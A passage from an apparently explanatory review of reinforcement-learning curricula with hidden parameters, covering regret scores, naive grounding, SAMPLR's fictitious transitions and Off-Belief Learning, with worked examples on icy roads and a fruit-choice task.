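These results show that stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues say that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy can do well on every level or because the usual regret estimates are too imprecise for the teacher to keep selecting levels with irreducible regret. Their maze experiments, by contrast, used exact regret. ReMiDi also has to determine whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level, which is easy in their deterministic environments but would require a learned model in random ones.

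BLP does not correct the student's beliefs about hidden parameters. Beukman and colleagues prove that a BLP policy acts like a Bayesian on every history it can reach, but the prior in their proof is the teacher's distribution from the round in which the history first occurs. In the fruit game, the first teacher already uses both kinds of level, so no later round can change the student's behavior. The student keeps eating banana 10 times in 13 and still earns 0.76 when apple is correct 99 percent of the time. If some levels labeled the correct fruit, BLP would teach the student to read the label, but the student would choose as before in levels without one.

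Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a refinement like BLP to deal with the irreducible regret gap. This can work when the student can distinguish the deployment levels from the ones with the most irreducible regret. The refinement does nothing in the unlabelled fruit game, which has the same kind of gap.

### What the usual scores do with a hidden coin

In practice, teachers estimate regret, and a hidden parameter can distort the estimate. For example, a student that always eats banana might train on levels where apple is the correct fruit 70 percent of the time. Just before eating, it predicts a return of 3.0 on every level because it cannot tell them apart. The next table shows several scores for that final choice, without discounting or averaging over time steps.

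| Score | Apple correct | Banana correct |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 3 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 7 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 or less | 7 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 3, or 0 if never solved | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 |

Positive value loss, PLR⊥'s score in the 2022 experiments, counts only the cases where the student does better than it predicted. Mead and colleagues remark that this seems mismatched with regret. When the coin is hidden, the score runs opposite to regret, because it rewards lucky guesses and ignores the levels where the student's regret lies. Maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the student's prediction from the best return it has ever had on the level, has the same fault here. Both scores would fill the buffer with levels where banana is correct, while an ideal teacher would fill it with levels where this student's choice of banana is wrong.

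This makes the switching in the fruit-choice runs harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's incentive to maximize regret, but the score they used does not create that incentive in this simple case. Exploration, errors in the value predictions and the student's progress through the rooms could all contribute to the switching. The same property of the score may help explain why PLR⊥ trained on too little ice in the driving experiment. A student that cannot see ice predicts an average result on every track, so ice-free tracks turn out better than predicted and receive higher scores.

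Mead and colleagues designed maximised negative advantage (MNA) to find harder levels. It measures how far the student's result fell below the best outcome it predicted during the episode. MNA matches true regret in the table, but only by coincidence. If apple were correct on 30 percent of the training levels, the student would predict 7, and MNA would score apple levels at 7, although nobody can earn more than 3 on them. Mead and colleagues derive the score from a lower bound on regret that assumes a deterministic environment and correct value predictions. With a hidden parameter, the bound fails even when each level is deterministic, because the student's prediction is an average over levels that look alike.

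They also set the score to zero on any level the student has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. This would also exclude apple levels until the student tried the apple once. The rule does not distinguish regret the student could remove from regret it could not.

Sampling for Learnability replaces regret with the score p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero on levels that the student always or never solves. It is a proxy for the edge of the student's abilities, not a direct measure of future improvement, so it can be high when a hidden coin leaves the student nothing to learn. A student that guesses evenly in a T-maze succeeds half the time on each version, and both versions receive the maximum score of 0.25. If the student always turns left, it always solves one version and never the other, so both score zero. If the environment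 tosses the coin in every episode instead of storing the result in the level, the student succeeds half the time whatever it does, and the score stays at 0.25.

Learnability has one advantage over regret in the fruit game. A student that picks apple with probability a succeeds at rate a where apple is correct and at rate 1 − a where banana is correct. The score is a(1 − a) in both cases, so the teacher does not favor either kind of level, and the mix of correct fruits stays unbiased. This symmetry is specific to a choice between two hidden answers. If a car finishes 95 percent of its dry drives and 50 percent of its icy ones, the scores are 0.0475 and 0.25, and a teacher that prioritizes levels by learnability will favor ice. Replacing regret with learnability therefore does not prevent CICS.

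In the Kinetix physics puzzles, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the two kinds of score can diverge for long periods of training. On the most complex puzzles, PLR kept prioritizing levels with low learnability and low solve rates. They note the resemblance to regret stagnation but do not claim that the regret there was irreducible. The unstable learning described earlier could also explain the mismatch.

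### The case for minimax regret

Minimax regret doesn't require the true distribution, which a developer may not know. Suppose a developer believes that apple is correct 70 percent of the time and trains a student that always eats banana. If the actual figure is 99 percent, this student earns 0.10 on average, while the minimax-regret student earns 0.76. Whatever q is, the minimax-regret student's average is at most 2.31 below the best possible. The largest shortfall is 3 for a student that always eats banana and 10 for one that always eats apple, so minimax regret protects considerably against a wrong bet on apple but only modestly against a wrong bet on banana. If the original estimate of 70 percent was right, the minimax-regret student earns 0.21 less on average than the student that always eats banana.

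The argument is much stronger for parameters that the student can see. If the student can identify its level, irreducible regret is zero under every distribution, so there is no irreducible regret gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of minimax regret is then within ε of the best average return under any distribution of levels. Conversely, any policy with that guarantee for every distribution is within ε of minimax regret. Their example is a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A student that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner does almost perfectly on average, but a regret-seeking teacher will find the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In their experiments, regret-based methods avoided this error more reliably than domain randomization, though not in every case.

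When a parameter is hidden, the student has to act on some assumption about how often each value occurs, and minimax regret derives those frequencies from the payoffs. This is reasonable when the developer has no information about the real frequencies. Often the developer has some, since road agencies may record ice and the designer of a game of chance knows its odds. A teacher that ignores this information sacrifices return to protect the student against distributions the developer can already rule out.

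## Keeping the hidden parameter out of the teacher's control

A developer who knows how often roads are icy can use that knowledge by leaving ice out of the teacher's choices. The teacher still picks the track, and the simulator adds ice at the true rate. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It requires the developer to split θ into a part v that the student can see, such as the shape of the track, and the hidden part θ′. With PLR⊥ as the teacher, each episode then has four steps:

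1. The teacher picks v, either by drawing a new one or by taking one from the buffer.
2. The simulator draws θ′ from the true distribution.
3. The student plays the episode, and trains on it if v came from the buffer.
4. The teacher scores the episode and stores the score with v, but does not store θ′.

The simulator has to repeat step 2 every time a track comes back from the buffer. If it sampled the ice once and stored it with the track, the teacher would again select icy or dry levels by their scores, as in ordinary PLR⊥.

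The scores still depend on θ′. Positive value loss favors lucky guesses, so a layout of rooms in the fruit-choice task can enter the buffer just because the student guessed the right fruit. This makes the teacher's choice of layouts noisier, but it doesn't bias the distribution of fruit, because the simulator redraws the fruit each time the layout comes up.

The simulator can pick a record at random from a representative file of recorded road conditions, so the developer doesn't need a formula for the true distribution.

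### Why the student's best policy is now correct

Under naive grounding, the training distribution is P(v) · P̄(θ′), so the teacher controls only the first factor. Once the student has seen v, that factor is the same for every value of θ′ and drops out of Bayes' rule:

P(θ′ | τ, v) ∝ P̄(θ′) · P̃(τ | v, θ′)

The student's belief therefore matches the one it would have under the true distribution. In the earlier example with 5 percent ice, the chance of ice after a drive begins without a slip is 2.3 percent, even if the teacher picks only hairpin bends. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about single steps. After each history, the expected reward and next state match those under the true distribution of θ′, so a policy that is optimal in training is also optimal for that distribution.

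Their version draws θ′ without conditioning on v, which is right only if the two are independent. Suppose 20 percent of roads are in the mountains, where 17 percent are icy, and the rest are in valleys, where 2 percent are icy. Overall, 5 percent of roads are icy. With the earlier payoffs and no early slip, the student should drive slowly when the chance of ice is above 8 percent. That means driving slowly in the mountains and fast in the valleys. If the simulator puts ice on 5 percent of roads everywhere, the student learns to drive fast in both places, and on real mountain roads it averages 1.5 points instead of 6.

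The remedy is to draw θ′ from its true distribution given v, written P̄(θ′ | v). If the teacher then makes 90 percent of training roads mountainous, ice appears on 15.5 percent of training roads, about three times its true share. This does no harm because the student can see which kind of road it is on and has the correct belief about ice for each. The total amount of ice in training can differ from the true amount as long as the probability of ice given the history matches.

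The argument also assumes that the student sees v before it matters. In the driving task, the camera shows only the track near the car, so the student can't see a bend until the car gets close. A teacher that favors winding tracks could teach the student to expect bends and brake too early on straight roads. Naive grounding corrects only the parameters the developer classed as hidden, but a parameter can be hidden at the start of an episode and visible later.

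### The fruit-choice experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested naive grounding on the fruit-choice task (Stochastic Fruit Choice). They built it with MiniHack, a library for making small environments inside the dungeon game NetHack. The agent sees a map of symbols and its own statistics, such as health, and can move in eight directions, kick, or eat.

A level has up to eight rooms, and each locked door between them takes a random number of kicks to open. Kicking a stone wall reduces the agent's health, and enough of these kicks kill it. The episode also ends after 250 steps or when the agent eats either fruit. An untrained agent acting at random will therefore rarely earn any reward on a level with many rooms.

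The true probability that apple is correct was 0.7, so the best policy always eats the banana and averages a return of 3.0. Jiang and colleagues compared domain randomization, PLR⊥, and PLR⊥ with naive grounding, training each for 200 million steps in 10 runs. They tested the agents on levels from the true distribution. A full run took about 192 hours with each method, so naive grounding added no noticeable computing time.

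An agent that always reaches a fruit earns an average return of between 2.1 and 3.0, depending on which fruit it eats. Domain randomization's return of about 1.0 therefore implies that its agents ate a fruit on only about a third to a half of the levels, and their main difficulty was getting through the rooms.

PLR⊥ had the lowest return of the three methods. The share of its training levels on which apple was correct varied widely, while with naive grounding it stayed at 0.7. With naive grounding, the teacher could still choose the rooms, and the number of rooms in the training levels grew as the student improved. At test time, agents trained this way solved levels with more rooms than agents trained with the other two methods.

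According to Jiang, neither domain randomization nor PLR⊥ produced an agent that consistently ate the banana, even after 200 million steps. Agents trained with naive grounding, however, eventually chose the banana whenever they completed a level.

Jiang and colleagues chose PPO's learning settings by training agents with domain randomization on a separate maze task. They used the same settings for all three methods, so the settings weren't chosen to suit naive grounding. They tuned PLR⊥'s replay rate and buffer size in a separate search.

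### Where the swings come from

Those replay settings help explain the swings. PLR⊥ ranked the stored levels by score and gave the level at rank r a weight of (1/r)^(1/0.3). With 4,000 levels in the buffer, the top level had about 87 percent of the total weight. Scores determined 70 percent of the replay probability and the age of the scores determined the other 30 percent, so the top level had about a 61 percent chance of being replayed next.

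In ordinary PLR⊥, the correct fruit on that level is fixed. If it is apple, apple is correct on most of the next training levels, until the refreshed score drops and another level takes the top rank. Even a teacher with no bias toward either fruit could therefore produce large swings. Naive grounding prevents these swings whatever their cause, because the simulator redraws the fruit even when the same rooms come up many times in a row.

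The experiment cannot separate this cause from the teacher's incentive to maximize regret, because naive grounding removes both.

### The runs at 0.5 and 0.3

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with apple as the correct fruit on 50 percent and on 30 percent of levels. The mix of PLR⊥'s training levels again swung between favoring one fruit and favoring the other, while naive grounding kept the share of apple levels at its true value. PLR⊥ was harmed less as the probability of apple moved away from 10/13, so naive grounding had a smaller advantage.

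Random variation in the rewards may matter as well as the size of the shift needed to reverse the student's preference. A correct banana gives a large reward but is uncertain, so a student needs many attempts to learn that bananas are better on average. The last column of the table gives roughly how many of each fruit the student must eat before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

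| Probability that apple is correct | Banana's average | Apple's average | Number of each fruit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 113 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 3 |

In the experiment, each PPO update used 8,192 steps, or about 33 episodes if all ran to the 250-step limit. At 0.3, a few completed levels are enough to show that banana is better. At 0.7, a single update provides little evidence about which fruit to prefer, so the student has to combine evidence from many updates. PLR⊥'s swings interfere with this, because the evidence may come mostly from apple levels in one update and mostly from banana levels in the next. Noisy evidence within each update could also help explain why domain randomization failed to settle on banana at 0.7, although its training levels had the right frequencies. Its agents reached the fruit too rarely to collect much evidence.

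### When the teacher gives up nothing useful

In the fruit-choice task, the hidden parameter affects only the last reward. Until the agent eats, levels where apple is correct and levels where banana is correct produce the same histories, with the same doors and the same symbols on the map. The student can practice every skill that banana levels require just as well on apple levels, so taking away the teacher's control over which fruit is correct doesn't limit what it can teach.

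Jiang and colleagues argue that, in general, losing control of the hidden parameter does not matter when the parameter has no effect on the distribution of histories until the final step. In that case their own correction, SAMPLR, is equivalent to naive grounding. The fruit-choice results therefore support both methods and cannot show which is better.

The condition is slightly too permissive if the hidden parameter makes a large reward very rare. Suppose that banana is correct on only 1 percent of levels but earns 1,000 points when it is. Always eating banana would average 10 points, more than three times as much as always eating apple. But a student that tries 100 bananas has a 37 percent chance of never being right, in which case it may conclude that bananas are worthless. A teacher that could make banana levels more common would let the student discover the reward, although the student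 would overestimate how often it occurs. This problem doesn't arise at probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, as in the experiment.

### One lesson per hundred episodes

Ice affects much more than the last reward. Once the car touches ice, it stops responding to the brakes, and the student has to recover from a skid, which it can only learn to do by skidding.

Suppose that a skid happens in 1 percent of episodes and that the student needs 1,000 skids to learn to recover. With naive grounding, this takes about 100,000 episodes. A teacher that could put ice in half of the episodes would need 2,000. Naive grounding also leaves long gaps between skids. The chance of going 200 episodes without one is 13 percent, and during such a gap the network keeps updating on dry roads and may lose some of what it learned.

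If the car skids badly on a level, ordinary PLR⊥ can replay that level with the same ice on the same bend, so the student can try again. Under naive grounding, the replayed level has the same bend but usually no ice.

The teacher can still help with the visible part of a rare situation. If one track in ten has a sharp bend and ice on the bend occurs independently in 1 percent of episodes, the student meets an icy sharp bend about once in 1,000 episodes. A teacher that picks only tracks with sharp bends raises this to once in 100, but no higher. If ice depends on something visible, as in the mountain example, the teacher can raise the chance of ice to 17 percent by choosing only mountain roads. In general, the limit is the hidden event's highest probability under any visible setting the teacher may choose.

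This problem comes from limited training rather than from the objective. With unlimited training, the student would handle every possible skid as well as its information allows. But if a clumsy recovery loses 20 points and skids occur in 1 percent of episodes, fixing it raises the average return by only 0.2 points. The learning algorithm therefore gets a weak signal, and a developer who looks only at average return might not notice the problem. Jiang and colleagues warn that a driving policy trained this way could be optimal on average and still fail to drive safely on ice, though such a policy would only be close to optimal, since better driving on ice would still raise its average a little. In their driving experiment, naive grounding did about as well as SAMPLR at the true ice rate but fell behind on icier tracks.

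The same scarcity affects testing. To estimate a failure probability of 1 percent with a standard error one tenth as large, a developer needs about 9,900 random episodes, and for a probability of 0.01 percent, about a million. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore simulate failures more often than they would occur and correct the estimate afterwards. *FIRE* (2022) applies the idea to training a system that decides when to move computing services between servers. Its simulator makes rare failures more frequent, and its learning update gives each outcome a weight that compensates for the change.

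## Resampling hidden parameters at each step: fictitious transitions

With naive grounding, the student has the right beliefs about ice but rarely skids. Jiang and colleagues propose SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the teacher put any amount of ice on the road. The student drives on that ice, so it skids and has to practice recovering. To judge an action, however, SAMPLR uses a second simulation that redraws the ice ahead of the car from the true distribution, given everything the student has seen so far.

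### The grounded objective

Let D be the distribution of histories that the student meets in training. SAMPLR trains the student to maximize

Ū_D(π) = E over τ ~ D of [ Ū(π | τ) ]

Here Ū(π | τ) is the return that policy π can expect after τ if the hidden parameters follow their true posterior:

Ū(π | τ) = E over θ′ ~ P̄(θ′ | τ) of [ Ū(π | τ, θ′) ]

The teacher affects only the outer average. In the earlier example with slipping wheels, a curriculum with 40 percent ice raises the share of drives that begin with a slip from 12.5 to 30 percent. The inner average still uses the true probabilities of ice, 24 percent after a slip and 2.3 percent otherwise. Driving fast is therefore worth −2 points after a slip and 8.9 points without one, while driving slowly is always worth 6. The student learns to drive slowly only after a slip, which is the best policy for the real roads. It also gets more than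 twice the usual practice with slips.

If D is the true distribution of histories, the objective is the ordinary expected return on real roads. Any other D weights the histories differently, but this doesn't change the best action after any history, as long as the student can choose its action for each one separately.

To estimate the inner average, SAMPLR has to sample states that the student could be in, given its history. Jiang and colleagues call the distribution of these states the belief model:

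B(s | τ) = Σ_θ′ P̄(s | τ, θ′) · P̄(θ′ | τ)

Sampling from this distribution takes two draws, first the hidden parameters θ′ from their true posterior and then a state s that fits both θ′ and the history. The second draw is trivial in the driving task because the simulator already has the car's exact position and speed, so only the ice is uncertain.

### One training step in two simulators

SAMPLR keeps the routine of PLR⊥, including the rule that the student doesn't train on newly drawn levels. On replayed levels, it changes what the student learns from. Jiang and colleagues run two copies of the driving simulator. The main one runs the level that the teacher picked, and the other, which they call the fictitious simulator, has the same track but its own ice. Each step then goes as follows:

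1. The car reaches some point on the track in the main simulator, with history τ.
2. The fictitious simulator copies the exact physical state of the main one.
3. It keeps the ice on the tiles that the car has already visited and redraws all the others from the true posterior given τ.
4. The student chooses an action, and both simulators carry it out.
5. The student learns from the reward and the next state in the fictitious simulator. This is the fictitious transition.
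6. The episode continues in the main simulator, and the fictitious simulator copies it again at the next step.

Suppose the teacher picks a track with ice on half of its tiles, and the car has crossed ten tiles, three icy and seven dry. The true prior for the ice rate is Beta(1, 15), so the posterior is Beta(1 + 3, 15 + 7) = Beta(4, 22), with a mean of 4/26, or about 15 percent. The fictitious simulator draws a rate q from this posterior and puts ice on each unvisited tile with probability q. The next tile is therefore icy half the time in the main simulator but about 15 percent of the time in the transitions the student learns from.

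A student that trains without the correction on the Beta(4, 4) curriculum from earlier would have a Beta(7, 11) posterior after the same ten tiles, and would put the chance of ice at 39 percent. Exactly three of the first ten tiles are icy on about 12 percent of that curriculum's tracks, compared with 3.6 percent of real ones, so the student also gets more practice with such histories. SAMPLR keeps this extra practice while correcting the overestimated chance of ice.

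Drawing a single q for the whole track matters when one action carries the car over more than one new tile. This can happen because the simulator repeats each action for eight frames. With a shared q, the next two tiles are both icy 2.8 percent of the time. If the simulator drew each tile separately with a 15 percent chance of ice, the figure would be 2.4 percent. The 2.8 percent figure is correct because ice on one tile makes ice on the next more likely.

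Successive fictitious transitions can contradict each other. A tile ahead of the car may be icy in one and dry in the next. This is harmless because the student never experiences them as a sequence, and each is only one sample of what could happen after the real history.

The episode has to continue in the main simulator. If it continued from the fictitious next state, every new tile would come from the true posterior given the tiles before it, and ice would appear at its true frequency over the whole drive. This would be equivalent to naive grounding, so skids would be just as rare.

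SAMPLR also uses the fictitious transitions to score levels, which weakens PLR⊥'s bias toward lucky levels. Because the fictitious simulator redraws the tiles ahead, a track no longer scores well just because those tiles happen to be dry. The level's own ice can still affect the score through the situations it creates, such as a car sliding sideways toward the grass.

### The temporal-difference error

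The student learns from the same prediction errors that PLR⊥ adds up to score levels, known as temporal-difference errors. For a fictitious transition, the standard form is

δ′ₜ = r′ₜ + γ V(s′ₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ)

where V is the student's prediction of the return still to come. Jiang and colleagues print the two value terms the other way round and without the discount, as r′ₜ + V(s′ₜ) − V(s′ₜ₊₁), and Jiang repeats this version in the 2023 thesis. It is almost certainly a misprint. If a skid lowers the predicted return from 100 to 60 and the reward for that step is −0.1, the standard error with γ = 0.99 is −40.7. The printed formula gives +39.9, which would train the student to skid.

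The paper also describes the choice of action in two ways. In the main text, the student acts on the real observation from the main simulator, but in the appendix its action comes from π(aₜ | s′ₜ), which depends on the fictitious state. The difference doesn't matter with black ice, because the simulators differ only in ice that the camera can't see, so both produce the same image.

The two descriptions also agree in other tasks if the belief model is exact, because any state it draws must fit the history, including the latest observation. An approximate belief model could draw a state whose observation differs from the real one. The student should then act on the real observation, because the objective measures how good its action is after the real history. In either version, the student must not receive the full fictitious state, which includes the ice, or it would learn to rely on information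 it won't have on the road.

### Whether errors summed over several steps stay unbiased

A single fictitious transition is a fair sample of what would happen next under the true distribution. But PPO, the learning algorithm in these experiments, doesn't judge an action by one transition. It estimates the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the student's usual behavior after that history, by adding up later errors as well:

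Âₜ = δ′ₜ + γλ δ′ₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δ′ₜ₊₂ + …

In the driving task, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9. Over a long episode, the first error has only about 11 percent of the total weight, and the error ten steps later still has 0.32 times the weight of the first. Those later errors start from main-simulator histories that the teacher's ice has affected, so they could reintroduce the teacher's bias.

When the value function is exact, V(τ) equals the true expected return V̄(τ) after every history. The reward plus the next prediction then equals the current prediction on average, as long as the student follows its own policy and the ice is drawn from the true posterior. This holds even after histories that the teacher has made far too common. The later errors therefore average zero and add only noise, so the sum of the errors has the same average as its first term, which is the true advantage.

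Now suppose that the value function is wrong by an amount e(τ), so that V = V̄ + e. In ordinary training, the mistake about the next history enters the sum twice, with a plus sign in one error and a minus sign in the following one. With λ = 1, the two cancel. In SAMPLR, the first comes from the fictitious next history and the second from the real one. On average, this pair leaves

γ ( Ē[e] − λ E[e] )

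where Ē averages over the next histories under the true posterior and E averages over those that the curriculum produces. If the two averages differ, the mistake remains even with λ = 1.

A two-step drive illustrates this. As before, 5 percent of real roads and 40 percent of training roads are icy, and there is no early slip. A student that drives fast earns nothing at the first step but finds out whether the road is icy. At the second step it earns 10 points on a dry road or loses 40 on ice. It predicts 6 points at the start, the payoff for driving slowly. On real roads, driving fast is worth 7.5 points on average, so its true advantage is 1.5. The table gives the average errors with γ = λ = 1.

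| Prediction after driving fast | First error | Second error | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 10 if dry, −40 if icy | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Untrained: 0 either way | −6 | −10 | −16 |
| Cannot tell dry from icy: −10 either way | −16 | 0 | −16 |

With an untrained value function, only the second error carries information about ice. By then the car has driven on the teacher's road, and the fictitious simulator keeps the ice on tiles the car has visited. The estimate of −16 equals the advantage of driving fast on the uncorrected curriculum, so the correction has no effect here.

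More training fixes this case. The last error in an episode depends only on the reward and the current prediction, so predictions near the end can become accurate first, followed by earlier ones. A value function that can represent a separate prediction for every history can therefore become exact under the true distribution. Until it does, its mistakes may push the policy in the wrong direction.

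The third case doesn't go away with training. This value function gives the same prediction whether the car is on a dry or an icy road, so it learns the average outcome in the curriculum. Using only the first error (λ = 0) wouldn't help, because that error already contains the wrong prediction.

It is hard to tell how much this affected the driving experiment. The network's input image doesn't show the ice, but it does show some effects of a skid, such as the car pointing the wrong way. Jiang and colleagues based their value of λ on their earlier car-racing experiments and did not vary it when tuning other settings, so their results don't show whether a shorter sum would have worked better.

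One possible remedy is to run the fictitious simulator for several steps after each redraw before using the value function. All the rewards from those steps would then follow the true distribution, and the estimate would depend less on V. This requires several simulated steps for each real one.

### A student that cannot remember the road

Limited memory can also undermine the correction to the policy. The posterior in SAMPLR uses an exact count of the icy and dry tiles the car has crossed, but the driving student sees one image at a time and has no such count.

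Suppose a student with no memory trains with SAMPLR on tracks from the Beta(4, 4) curriculum. On average, five of the first ten tiles are icy, so the true posterior's chance of ice on the next tile averages (1 + 5)/26, or 23 percent. The student can't distinguish tracks that had a lot of ice from those that had little, so it acts on this average. That is better than the 50 percent it would learn without the correction, but the right figure for this student on real roads is 6.25 percent.

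The problem gets worse as the drive goes on. After 100 tiles, the average is 51/116, or 44 percent, because the posterior correctly reflects that most of these tracks are icy. A student with a good memory would use this information only on the icy tracks, but one without memory applies the average everywhere and becomes too cautious.

So SAMPLR does not remove the teacher's influence from a student that treats different histories alike. The driving network, whose dashboard gives it a little information about the past, falls between the two extremes.

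### The origin in Off-Belief Learning

The fictitious transition comes from research on cooperation between agents. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues wanted to stop agents that train together from developing codes that nobody else understands.

Their toy example is a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small fixed reward. Agents that train together learn a code for the light and score 10. The code is arbitrary, so when Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, about half of the pairs had opposite codes and scored −10.

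In Off-Belief Learning, each agent treats its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, while assuming that everyone will play the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of a situation in which player i has seen the history τⁱ is

V^(π₀→π₁)(τⁱ) = E over τ ~ B_π₀(τⁱ) of [ V^π₁(τ) ]

where τ is the full course of the game, including what player i can't see. If π₀ acts at random, the light tells Bob nothing about the pet. Alice therefore does best to remove the barrier, and the pair scores 5 points whichever training runs the two agents come from.

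Jiang and colleagues treat the teacher as a partner that makes all its moves before the episode starts. These moves are the hidden parameters.

| Off-Belief Learning | SAMPLR |
|---|---|
| The partner's past actions | The teacher's choice of level |
| The policy the partner really followed | The curriculum |
| The assumed past policy π₀ | Drawing hidden parameters from the true distribution |
| Information the player cannot see, such as the pet | Hidden parameters, such as the ice |
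| Beliefs based on π₀ | The true posterior given the history |
| The partner plays π₁ from now on | The teacher does nothing more |

A student trained on an uncorrected curriculum learns what the teacher's habits in choosing levels imply about the road, which is useful only while that teacher is choosing them.

Hu and colleagues also considered a more direct method that resembles naive grounding. All players follow π₀ up to some step, and the agent trains only on what it does at that point. This gives the agent the right beliefs without resampling, but random play seldom reaches the situations good players reach. Hu and colleagues therefore let the agents play their current policy and used fictitious transitions to correct what the agents learned.

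Off-Belief Learning's assumption can hurt performance after training, because real partners don't act at random and an agent that ignores the meaning of their actions gives up useful information. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the first version of Off-Belief Learning averaged 20.9 when playing with a copy of itself, while agents trained by another method that allows more conventions averaged 24.1. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the difference by repeating the procedure, using each new policy as the next π₀. SAMPLR's assumption is false only during training. On real roads there is no teacher, so ice follows the distribution SAMPLR assumes, provided the developer has estimated it correctly.

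Off-Belief Learning also avoids mixing real and fictitious errors in one sum. Its learning target for an action is the fictitious rewards up to the player's next turn plus the predicted value at that point. Hu and colleagues used this one-turn target for their method and a three-step target for the agents they compared it with. An inaccurate value function can still distort the one-turn target, but later errors from the real game don't enter it.

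Fictitious transitions are harder to use with a recurrent network, which normally processes a whole recorded game in one pass. Each fictitious transition branches off the real game at a different point, so a single pass can't cover them all. Hu and colleagues computed the targets during play and stored them with the game. Stored targets can go out of date as the network improves, but the team found training fairly stable because new games quickly replaced old ones. The driving student has no recurrent layer, so it doesn't have this problem.

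### Resets, belief models and computing time

All the teachers discussed so far need a simulator that can start an episode on a chosen level. SAMPLR needs one that can also copy a state from the middle of an episode and change only its hidden parameters. Jiang and colleagues argue that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators that already allow this or can easily be adapted. Where that is impossible, they suggest learning a model of the environment, which they leave to future work. They used a perfect model as their second simulator to test the correction without the errors of a learned model.

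SAMPLR also requires the true posterior. For the ice, computing it only takes counting, because the Beta distribution has a simple update rule. For hidden parameters without such a rule, Jiang and colleagues suggest training a network to predict them from histories collected in a representative selection of environments.

The selection has to be representative because a network trained this way learns the frequencies in its training data. If a developer trained it on levels from a curriculum with 40 percent ice, it would estimate the chance of ice after a drive without a slip at 22.9 percent instead of 2.3 percent. SAMPLR would then draw the fictitious ice from the curriculum's posterior, and the student would learn the bias that SAMPLR is meant to remove. Data from the true distribution avoids this but contains few examples of unusual histories. A teacher that favors unusual histories will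 therefore use the network where it has had the least training.

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on how well a learned belief model can replace an exact one. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The researchers trained a network to predict a player's hand one card at a time, basing each prediction on the previous ones. Before each move, the player sampled possible hands from the network and simulated how the game would continue.

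Simulations with learned beliefs gave 55 to 91 percent of the improvement from exact beliefs, depending on how many steps they looked ahead. The fastest version was about 36 times faster than the exact method, and the best-performing version was 4.6 times faster. In a variant of the game with seven cards per hand, the exact method ran out of memory, while the learned one still improved the score.

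The network was less accurate than the exact calculation, especially late in the game. Simulating to the end of the game also worked slightly worse than stopping after 16 steps and using a predicted value. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations lead to situations that were rare in training, where both the beliefs and the predicted values are unreliable. The network failed to produce usable hands in 0.1 percent of games with full-length simulations and in 0.0083 percent of games with the shorter ones. These experiments used the belief model to choose moves during play, not to train a policy, but SAMPLR with a learned belief model would have the same problem in unfamiliar situations.

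The second simulator also slows training. Five million training steps in the driving task took 42 hours with SAMPLR and about 24 with each of the other methods. In the Off-Belief Learning experiments, which used a learned belief model, Hu and colleagues needed one or two graphics processors to run that model, in addition to the three that trained the agent.

This extra time complicates the comparison with naive grounding, because Jiang and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps. In the 42 hours that SAMPLR needed, a student trained with naive grounding could have taken about 8.75 million steps instead of 5 million and encountered about 75 percent more ice. The experiment therefore shows which method learns more from the same number of steps, but not which produces the better driver in the same amount of time.

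## What is proved about SAMPLR and what the driving experiment found

Jiang and colleagues prove two things about SAMPLR. First, a student that maximizes the grounded objective makes the right decisions for the true distribution, even though a teacher chose its training levels. Second, if the teacher always picks the levels where the student falls furthest short of optimal performance, the student ends up close to optimal on every level, however rare. Both proofs take only a few lines, but they depend on conditions that the driving experiment only partly met.

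### A biased curriculum with the right optimum

Let D again be the distribution of histories in training, and let π* be a policy that maximizes the average of Ū(π | τ) over D. The argument that π* is also optimal under the true distribution has three steps:

1. The policy can see the history, so it can choose its action after each history separately.
2. The average is therefore at its maximum only if Ū(π* | τ) is at its maximum for every history τ in D. If one of these values could be higher, changing the policy after that history would raise the average.
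3. Ū(π | τ) already uses the true probabilities of the hidden parameters given τ, so maximizing it means acting optimally under the true distribution after τ.

The teacher sets each history's weight in the average. The size of a weight makes no difference in step 2, as long as the weight is positive.

Step 2 is less obvious than it looks because decisions at different points in a drive affect each other. For example, whether to brake now depends on how the car will drive later. The argument still works because a Bayesian's plans are consistent over time. If a plan is the best one at the start, the rest of it is still the best after any later history the plan can lead to. A single policy can therefore be optimal after all histories. Minimax regret lacks this property, as Beukman and colleagues showed with their 100-dollar bet.

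The result covers only histories that occur in training. If no training drive begins with a slip, a student can do anything after a slip and still maximize the objective.

### Close to optimal on every level

Real training stops short of the optimum, so a useful guarantee has to allow for an error ε. If ε is 0.1, a student meets the standard when its average return on real roads is within 0.1 points of the best possible. A level with a probability of 0.001 lowers that average by only a thousandth of the student's shortfall on it, so the student could fall 100 points short on this level and still meet the standard. A car that drives very well on dry roads but spins off at a rare icy bend could therefore meet it too.

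If the average shortfall is at most ε and a level makes up a share w of the distribution, the shortfall on that level can be as large as ε/w but no larger. A curriculum that makes the level more common lowers this limit. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Distribution with an average shortfall of 0.1 | Share of the rare level | Largest possible shortfall on it |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.1% | 100 |
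| Curriculum that favors the rare level | 10% | 1 |
| Only the levels with the largest shortfall | Any | 0.1 |

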